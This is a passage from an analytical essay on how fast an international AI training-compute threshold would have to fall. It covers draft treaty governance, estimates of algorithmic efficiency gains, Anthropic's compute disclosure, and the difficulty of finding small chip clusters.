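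The draft leaves unclear whether the Director-General could renew an emergency cut when it expired. If so, one official could keep a lower limit in place indefinitely. The draft also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and a state might try to use that veto before the thirty days were over. The Director-General would have a personal reason to be careful. The council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once, so anyone who wants a second term has to keep both countries satisfied.

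### The version without a veto

An earlier version of the treaty gave the great powers much less control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training thresholds, the same thirty-day emergency power and the same cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which is twice the level the book had called clearly safe.

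In that version, the council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. If they cannot agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Only ten members need to be present, so six states could keep a lower threshold in force even if the United States and China both objected.

This would almost rule out deadlock, but it is hard to imagine either superpower accepting it. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that the treaty cannot work without these two countries. They also argue that the treaty can change faster if fewer states have to agree, but this holds only when the two countries do agree.

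The November version has a stricter rule for approving individual runs. In the earlier version, a developer could normally go ahead if the international agency had not replied within thirty days. The November version requires written permission from both countries, so an unresolved disagreement now stops the run. A disagreement about the thresholds now leaves them unchanged.

The 2026 versions keep the November rules. The conference paper by Scher and colleagues repeats the thresholds and the argument about threefold progress. MIRI's summary keeps the thirty-day power and the veto, and suggests the United States and China may remain the only council members permanently. It also compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Neither version lowers the 10^24 limit to account for the time elapsed, so at g = 3 the limit allowed about 1.7 times as much effective compute in May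 2026 as in November 2025.

### Four ways to set the rate

The draft treaty relies on both a technical body and consensus among the great powers to change the threshold. States could also use an automatic formula, or a state that relies on deterrence could announce the threshold on its own.

| Who or what sets the number | Speed | Who could bend it to their interests | If states disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
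| Automatic formula | Immediate | Whoever negotiates g at the start | The number keeps falling |
| Technical body with the final decision | Days | Governments that appoint its head, and companies that supply its data | The body's number applies |
| Great-power consensus | Days if both agree, otherwise never | The great powers | The old number stays |
| Deterring state's announcement | Immediate | The state that makes it | Each state may follow its own number |

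Under a formula, a state that wanted to keep training would need its rival's consent to stop the next cut. But a formula would work badly with a research freeze. If the treaty assumed a g of 3 and the freeze stopped all progress, the training limit would fall from 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years, which would make it 81 times too strict. Almost all the training that the treaty was meant to allow under supervision would then be illegal.

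A technical body could avoid this mistake by looking at the evidence, and it could respond within days to a breakthrough that no formula had predicted. But Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. States would also have to accept a number they could not overrule, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can vote on its limits, though they can be outvoted.

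Great-power consensus is probably the only one of the four options that both the United States and China would sign. It is also the worst at lowering a threshold that one of them wants to keep, and it gives other countries almost no say. A small state whose only large cluster is about to exceed a new limit can send the council a recommendation, which the council may ignore. The two powers could also agree on exceptions that suit their own industries.

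A deterring state can change its threshold overnight without asking anyone. But its rival has no reason to believe the new threshold reflects a fair estimate of g, and may announce a different one. Carlsmith considers restraint through mutual sabotage "dangerously unstable," partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. If one side kept changing its threshold, this restraint would be even less stable.

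The draft treaty could reduce the problem of deadlock by keeping an emergency cut in force after thirty days until both countries agreed to undo it, instead of letting it lapse. Either country could then prolong a mistaken cut that hurt its rival's industry, but the treaty could limit the damage by capping such cuts at, for example, a factor of three a year. Scher and colleagues do not propose this. Under their rule, a state that fails to get a lower limit from the council might announce its own and threaten to enforce it, which is the kind of confrontation the treaty is supposed to prevent.

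## Late 2025 to 2026: how fast the threshold would have to fall

How fast a compute threshold should fall depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks each year. The draft treaty of November 2025 used a g of about 3, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspected the true figure was much higher. Later estimates mostly support that suspicion but vary widely. Over three years, the threshold would have to fall 8-fold if g is 2, and more than 200,000-fold if g is 60.

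### Where the threefold figure came from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got their figure of 2.8 for 2012 to 2023 (with a range from 1.8 to 5.3) by fitting a statistical model that related how well each language model predicted text to its size, training data and date. They credited better algorithms with any improvement that size and data could not explain.

That estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training that has since taught models to reason through hard problems. It may also be too high for its own period. Developers were training larger models in those years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this might reduce the total gain from about 22,000-fold to about 2,200-fold. Spread over the whole period, the correction would lower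 g from 2.8 to about 2.2.

Estimates of g also depend on which level of performance a researcher chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied programs that label photographs from ImageNet. On average, better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. But when they estimated the rate separately for several levels of accuracy, the results varied by more than a factor of ten:

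| Accuracy on ImageNet | Compute needed halves every | Equivalent g |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000 |

An early program could reach 60 percent accuracy with some extra compute, so better algorithms saved only a moderate amount. To reach 88 percent, the same program might have needed an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all of that improvement is due to better algorithms. Only the newest programs came close to 88 percent, so the last figure in the table probably reflects a few programs over a short time and is not a reliable guide to a whole year of progress. The pattern still matters for a compute threshold, because dangerous capabilities are likely to be among the most difficult to reach, where the compute needed seems to fall fastest.

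### A sixfold estimate from many tests

AI models now improve so quickly that most tests stop being useful within a year or two. A weak model scores near zero and a strong one near 100 percent, and neither score says much about how good the model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The predicted score is

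score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b.

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, and the saving is

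g = exp(Δb/k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share training methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

This calculation relies heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The second generation of Llama alone would give a g of 4, while Llama 3.1 would give 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Epoch AI, the research organization where three of the five authors work, gives only the sixfold figure in its summary for general readers, so a government that based its schedule on that summary would have little idea how uncertain the figure was.

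The sixfold estimate is also for the most capable models, whose developers may have made up for mediocre algorithms by spending more on compute. For the models with the best algorithms, Ho and colleagues estimated a g of about 9, with a range from 3 to 40. A state that fears a well-run secret project should probably give more weight to the higher figure.

### Measuring catch-up directly

To isolate the effect of the final training run, the sixfold estimate excludes models known to be distilled, which are trained partly on the output of a stronger model. But distillation is an obvious way to build a dangerous model with little compute, so an estimate used to set a compute threshold should arguably include distilled models.

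A more direct method does include it. It fixes a level of capability, finds each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the minimum falls. It requires no assumption about k. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, it gives a g of 16 using the median across capability levels, and 57 using an average weighted toward levels with more data. Rounded, the higher figure matches the 60 at the top of the range that Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*.

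The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index that averages about ten tests. Its results range from about 2 to 30,000, depending on the capability level. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and scored higher, although Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, g would be about 40.

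However, Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to run. Some of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by greater compute use after training. This matters little if a single answer is dangerous, such as working instructions for a pathogen, because even a long answer takes little compute. It matters more if the danger comes from running thousands of copies for months.

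Inefficient models explain part of the highest estimate, but removing two of them still leaves it far above 3. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for using a great deal of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next one to match it seems to be a huge advance, even if its methods are ordinary. Removing both models lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

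Newer models may also look more capable than they are, because developers increasingly train them with popular tests in mind and test questions leak into the training data. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses much the same method and gets a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400. For catch-up in 2023 to 2025, a g between 10 and 20 seems more plausible than 3 or 60, but the evidence is too weak to rule out either.

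### Which rate a threshold should follow

A declining schedule should follow catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed dangerous level of capability. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much the leading models improve because of better algorithms. If the leading companies' algorithms improve by a factor of 6 in a year while followers learn to match last year's best model with a sixteenth of the compute, a threshold set at the compute used to train that model has to fall by a factor of 16.

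Followers have an advantage because they know the capability is achievable, can read whatever the leader has published, and can train on the output of the leader's model.

But if the threshold works, nobody has built a dangerous model for others to copy, so the compute needed to train one may fall more slowly than the catch-up estimates suggest. Once a state secretly trains such a model, or an exempt laboratory like the one in Miotti's plan builds it openly, the catch-up rate applies and the threshold may need a sudden large cut. Existing models, which the draft treaty would let people keep, already narrow the gap between the two rates because people can use them to write training data and improve code.

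The rate for an average developer would also be too low for a deterrence threshold, which is aimed at states that can hire excellent researchers and keep their discoveries secret.

### Why small runs may gain less

The evidence that small models gain less from better algorithms comes mainly from comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of text prediction to 29-fold at a harder one. If the trend continues up to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute that developers typically used in 2023, the change of design alone would give a gain of several hundredfold.

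In the paper, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 total about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute but less than 100-fold for very small models. Over eleven years, that is a g of about 2.1 for the large models and at most 1.5 for the small ones. At the smallest scales, better algorithms may have helped less than better chips did.

If this pattern holds for future methods, the threshold could fall more slowly as it gets lower. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 3 for runs above 10^24 FLOP and 1.5 below. A threshold that started at 10^26 would reach 10^24 after 4.2 years, but it would take another 11.4 years to reach 10^22. With a constant g of 3, that second drop would also take 4.2 years. The slower decline would give governments much more time before the limit reached ordinary computers.

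Relying on this would be risky. The transformers in these experiments had at most about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's large models, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The study also leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models and most of the recent work on training data. Ho and colleagues also raise the possibility that the compute needed might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they did not have enough data to test it.

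A cap on training might then lower g as well as limit compute, because researchers restricted to small runs would miss some of the best methods. But a treaty's technical staff could dismiss a method as harmless because it saves almost no compute in a small test, even though it might save a great deal in an illegal run a thousand times larger.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect on current estimates is probably small. He is discussing whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but his argument also applies to thresholds. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Part of that gain exists only because the newer run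 was larger. If the company had tried the new methods at the old size, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain.

Davidson made up these numbers to illustrate the point. A threshold that fell by a factor of 3.3 a year when the right factor was 2.5 would be 2.4 times too strict after three years, a small error compared with the gap between the published estimates. The bias is small in this example because the company's compute only tripled between the two measurements. Compute grew by many orders of magnitude over the decade that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers, so scale dependence could have a much larger effect on its estimates.

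Negotiators face a further difficulty because the measured rate depends on which older method serves as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts," a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. One government could cite the first comparison to demand a yearly cut in the threshold, and another could cite the second to refuse it, both using correct measurements. A treaty that lowers the threshold on an automatic schedule would therefore have to name the baseline.

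### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

Most of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used, because the companies usually keep the figures secret. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed some information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article mainly about limiting AI by how well models predict text. He wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, that some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

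A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's order and California's SB 53, would therefore miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes comments made the same day by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended since June 2026 that the figure be lowered to 10^25 for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

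A tenfold cut corresponds to 2.1 years of progress at a g of 3, or ten months at a g of 16. According to this account, McCandlish did not derive the new figure from an efficiency rate. He also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, because the size of a single run is not informative enough.

Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that some estimates of g are too low. If outsiders think a model used more compute than it did, they underestimate how efficient its algorithms were. Suppose they estimated the compute of older models correctly but overestimated that of the newest ones by a factor of three. Over two years, this error would make a true g of 10 look like 6. If they overestimated the compute of old and new models by the same factor, the error would cancel out.

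Such errors happen. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26. He made this correction in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov also pointed out that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then could train a similar model with about 10^26.

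backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller secret clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under such a plan could not last as long as its designers expected.

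That seems right for agreements with high limits, but less so for strict ones. A training run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 8,000 H100 chips a year if they run at 40 percent of their rated speed. The chips would cost roughly $250 million, and the cluster would be 500 times larger than the draft treaty allows without inspection, which is 16 chips. Sixteen chips could train such a model in a year only after better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of 500, which would take 5.7 years at a g of 3 or 2.2 years at a g of 16. So the disclosure does not yet put frontier models within reach of a small secret cluster, but combined with a high g it would do so within a few years.

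### Sudden jumps

A single g also does not show sudden advances such as the transformer, which brought a roughly sevenfold gain. Suppose a government keeps its threshold at a tenth of the dangerous level and a similar invention appears. The margin would immediately shrink from tenfold to 1.4-fold. If the government then stopped lowering the threshold for lack of agreement, ordinary progress at a g of 3 would use up the remaining margin in less than four months.

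A more recent jump may have been larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. A jump of that size would use up a tenfold margin at once.

An international body might be able to notice such changes in time. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which AI capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, and it usually detected the change within two or three months. A delay of that length would do little harm in itself. If g rose from 3 to 9, a threshold still falling at the old rate would be only 1.3 times as high as it should be after three months.

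False alarms are a bigger problem. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to identify cases that need more investigation. The method also needs many test scores from new models. A treaty that stopped most large training runs would make those scores scarce, and a secret project would not supply any.

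On real data, the method found that capabilities began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models became common. A forecast made in September 2024 from earlier trends would have been somewhat too low for the following year. However, capabilities can improve faster because developers use more compute, so an acceleration does not necessarily mean that g has changed.

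### When AI does the research

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving algorithms. As AI does more of it, past values of g may become a poor guide to future ones. The best public evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

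In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates from this that algorithmic efficiency is improving two to three times as fast as before. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if capability improves twice as fast and compute grows no faster than before, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

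Because g compounds, a faster pace would raise it a great deal. At twice the pace, a year brings the progress of two earlier years, so a g of 3 becomes 3^2, or 9. At three times the pace, it becomes 3^3, or 27. If g had been 6, it would now be between 36 and 216. A schedule based on the progress of 2012 to 2023, or even of 2024, would fall far behind.

There are good reasons to doubt the higher figures. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate also concerns the leading edge at one company, which does not share its methods. Other developers would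 benefit only if they discovered the same methods, stole them or had similar AI of their own.

A deterrence threshold still has to allow for the fastest plausible project. A state that had AI as useful for research as Anthropic's could improve its algorithms in secret, and its rivals would learn of the faster pace of improvement much later, if at all.

The acceleration might continue or fade. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep speeding itself up with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. For this to happen, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and need less compute for the tasks it can already do, and both changes have to be fast enough. Research kept speeding itself up in 49 percent of his simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45 percent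 of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other factors combined.

So a declining schedule depends most on the number that Tadepalli would most like better data on. In the simulations where research speeds itself up, no constant g would be adequate for long. A limit on training runs might not prevent this acceleration, since AI can do research without anyone training a larger model. The limit would help only if researchers needed large runs to discover or test their ideas, as the work on scale dependence suggests they might.

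### The cost of a wrong rate

Suppose a treaty lowers its threshold at an assumed rate, g0, while the true rate is g. After t years, the threshold is too high by a factor of

(g/g0)^t.

The table shows the result for a schedule that assumes a g of 3. The last column gives the time until the threshold rises above the danger level if it started at a tenth of that level.

| True g | Too high after one year | Too high after three years | Tenfold margin gone after |
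|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 8 times | 3.3 years |
| 9 | 3 times | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 16 | 5.3 times | about 150 times | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 20 times | 8,000 times | 9 months |

Parties to a treaty that assumed a factor of 3 would have about three years to discover the mistake if the sixfold estimate is right, but less than a year and a half if the median catch-up estimate is right. The draft treaty's review, held every three years, would come only just in time in the first case and too late in the second.

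Governments could assume a high g to be safe, but overestimating it also causes problems. Suppose they chose 16 and the true rate was 3. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 2.4 × 10^20 after three years, which one H100 running at full rated speed could reach in under three days. A limit of 3.7 × 10^22 would have given the same protection. At the lower limit, the treaty would ban a great deal of harmless training, and states would have to enforce the ban against many more people.

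A regulator who only asks for reports and tests can overestimate how fast the threshold must fall without doing much harm. A state that threatens sabotage has more to lose from overestimating or underestimating it, so it might use a fast-falling threshold to decide which projects to inspect, and require evidence about a particular project before attacking it.

More frequent reviews would limit both mistakes. If reviewers corrected the threshold completely every year, a schedule that assumed a yearly factor of 3 when the true factor was 16 would never leave the threshold more than 5.3 times too high, so a tenfold margin would be enough. But reviewers would need to know how much compute a dangerous model required that year. Even with data on 179 models, Ho and colleagues could only narrow the yearly factor to between 1 and 50. Reviewers would probably do better with confidential training records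 from the main developers, because they would not have to guess how much compute each model had used. McCandlish said that even Anthropic's limited disclosure put it at a competitive disadvantage.

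## 2026: when the threshold reaches universities, firms and small states

Most plans to limit AI through computing power assume that few organizations have enough of it to matter. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this concentration among the features that make computing easier to verify than data or algorithms. That advantage shrinks each year as the threshold falls. Once training a dangerous model takes only a few dozen chips, ordinary firms and university departments will own enough chips to do it.

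### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a compute threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and falls by a factor of 3 or 6 each year. To see whom it would affect, one can convert each level into the number of H100-equivalents needed to finish a run of that size in 90 days. At 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time.

AI companies are far above the top of this range. Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio alone uses 691 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so Prometheus could power around 690,000 of them.

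National supercomputers are smaller. Germany's JUPITER opened in 2025 with about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI opened the same year with 5,448, and Switzerland's Alps, which opened in 2024, has more than 10,000. A university cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten mention draws half a megawatt, enough for about 500 H100s. A firm could buy a standard eight-chip server for about $250,000 at 2025 prices.

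| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Who has that many or more | Date at g = 3 | Date at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | AI companies and their cloud providers (Meta's Prometheus: about 690,000) | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $100 million | National supercomputers, including those of smaller states (JUPITER: 24,000; Alps: over 10,000; Isambard-AI: 5,448) | January 2029 | March 2028 |
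| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | University clusters (one with about 500) | February 2031 | June 2029 |
| 10^23 | 32 | $1 million | Firms and university departments with four standard servers | March 2033 | October 2030 |
| 10^22 | 3 | $100,000 | Anyone with one standard server | April 2035 | January 2032 |

Many clusters are larger than the minimum in their row, so the threshold reaches them sooner. At g = 3, JUPITER could complete a prohibited run by March 2027, Isambard-AI by July 2028 and the university cluster by September 2030. At g = 6, the dates are February 2027, December 2027 and April 2029.

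These dates may be too late. A run that lasts a year needs only about a quarter as many chips, which brings every date forward by 15 months at g = 3 or nine months at g = 6. Owners also replace their chips with better ones. If the university's computing power doubled every 2.1 years, the threshold would reach it in November 2029 instead of September 2030. If g were 16, the median estimate for catch-up progress, the threshold would fall to 10^24 by August 2028.

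The starting point of 10^26 FLOP is an assumption, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for outright bans, one starting at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. That thousandfold range equals 6.3 years of progress at g = 3 and 3.9 years at g = 6. A schedule that began at 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty, would affect large university clusters from the first day.

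### How small a cluster inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, studied how enforcement gets harder as dangerous projects need fewer chips. They found that inspectors could still track new chips, because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. Inspectors could also still prevent misuse of the chips they monitor, if necessary by cutting the power. Both jobs would get more expensive, but neither would suddenly become impossible. The search for existing undeclared chips would fail first.

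A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. A program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

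On the illustrative schedule, 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a prohibited run by the end of 2027 at g = 3, or by August 2027 at g = 6. So satellites might stop being a reliable check within about a year. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 relies on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that deliberate concealment is hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

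There are also many more small sites than large ones. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Electricity records would not help much, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

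Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions in an appendix to their draft treaty. They consider satellite images and power monitoring very useful for verifying another country's clusters of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000, satellites help only somewhat, and at 100 neither method works. For these smaller clusters, they would rely on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market.

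The appendix also sets deadlines for registering clusters. Governments would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest of the clusters that the treaty covers, down to 16, within two years. They would never register single chips. These deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100, for example, would need 117 days. (The appendix assumes that each chip works about 2.5 times as fast as in the table above, partly because it counts 8-bit operations.)

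If the limit fell to 10^23 FLOP, the cluster of 100 could reach it in 12 days instead of 117. Inspectors would therefore have less time to find each cluster, as well as more clusters to find.

Sales records may be the best way to find small clusters, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, although it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They point out that governments that tracked every new chip would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. A government that expects to lower its threshold would therefore do well to register small clusters years before the threshold reaches them.

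### Who answers for a private cluster

A deterrence threshold is a warning to governments, but at 10^24 FLOP a professor could cross it. The threat cannot deter a government from a training run it does not know about. At most, it gives the government a reason to watch its universities and companies more closely.

The draft treaty makes each state responsible for finding the clusters within its borders. Owners must report to their national authorities, and the state must then convince its rivals that it has found every cluster. Barnett notes that this can be difficult even for an honest state, particularly if it has chips in military data centers that it does not want foreigners to enter.

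The owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Many research groups may share a university cluster, and some of their members may be abroad. If a researcher in one country rents chips in a second country from a company based in a third, each government can say that another was responsible. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility but warn that legal questions and disputes over sovereignty may cause enforcement to fail before technical limits do.

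The cluster's operator is probably the best party to hold responsible, because it knows how many chips each job used and for how long. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could use these records to show that any unexplained computing time is too short for a prohibited run. Inspectors would check the records by repeating some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.

Ruling out a training run above the threshold gets harder as the threshold falls. A cluster of 500 H100s provides about 1.08 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the speed assumed in the table, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator can rule one out by accounting for just over a third of the cluster's time. To rule out a run of 10^23 FLOP, the operator has to account for about 93.5 percent. For 10^22 FLOP, the figure is more than 99 percent, including the time students spent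 on failed experiments.

### Threats against many small or friendly states

Even if the United States could credibly threaten to sabotage a secret Chinese superintelligence project, few would believe a threat to sabotage a supercomputer at the University of Bristol because the threshold had just fallen below its capacity. Yet Britain, Germany and Switzerland are among the first countries the illustrative schedule would affect.

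A great power has less reason to fear retaliation from a small state than from another great power, so some of its threats might be more credible. But it would have to make many more threats and would make more mistakes. Suppose intelligence agencies wrongly suspected one site in a thousand. They would make about one false accusation at most if they had to watch only the largest data centers, but 10 to 30 if they had to watch every site with enough power for 100 H100s.

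Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to cooperate. But if those states had enough untracked chips, governments might no longer be able to restrain AI at all.

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes an agreement in which the United States and China could destroy each other's new data centers if the other side did something extremely threatening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group, says in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that destroying computing capacity should have such serious consequences that a state would do it only as a last resort. He discusses a case in which a Chinese company's new training method alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. He says a threat to destroy China's computing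 capacity might not be credible in that case, so the United States might turn to tariffs and other diplomatic pressure. A university cluster that slightly exceeds this year's limit would usually be even less alarming.

Smaller states would also have to accept limits others had negotiated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that under Plan A they would follow the rules as observers with little or no vote. In return they would get data centers on their territory, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The post calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

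That may be true while dangerous models need 10^26 FLOP or more. But Germany, Switzerland and Britain already have enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, so at that level the two great powers would need their cooperation. A small state that had bought a supercomputer legally would have good reason to resent a limit that made the machine unusable a few years later, especially if it had no say in the decision. The state would be more likely to accept the limit if it got access to better computing elsewhere. Barnett also warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

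### When restricting compute stops working

According to Barnett, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and every model trained below the threshold remains safe. Continued algorithmic progress eventually breaks both conditions. Barnett expects compute restrictions to become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

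If a consumer card has a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, then under the illustrative schedule with g = 3, a single card could first complete a prohibited 90-day run roughly between May 2037 and June 2038. At g = 6, the date would fall between May 2033 and January 2034, and at g = 16, in the first half of 2031 or soon after.

Restraint could fail much earlier. Barnett doesn't give a date, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Governments might realize only afterward that they had waited too long. Barnett therefore advises them to prepare while most AI chips are still in relatively few large data centers. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and a small share of the world's chips can still be enough for a large training run.

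Barnett thinks a state's refusal to allow inspections can be reversed, but that the spread of chips is difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

Once a dangerous model exists, the training threshold could become irrelevant long before it reaches universities. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. If a dangerous model leaked in 2028, a university with a single server might be able to run it years before the university could train one.

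### Letting the threshold expire

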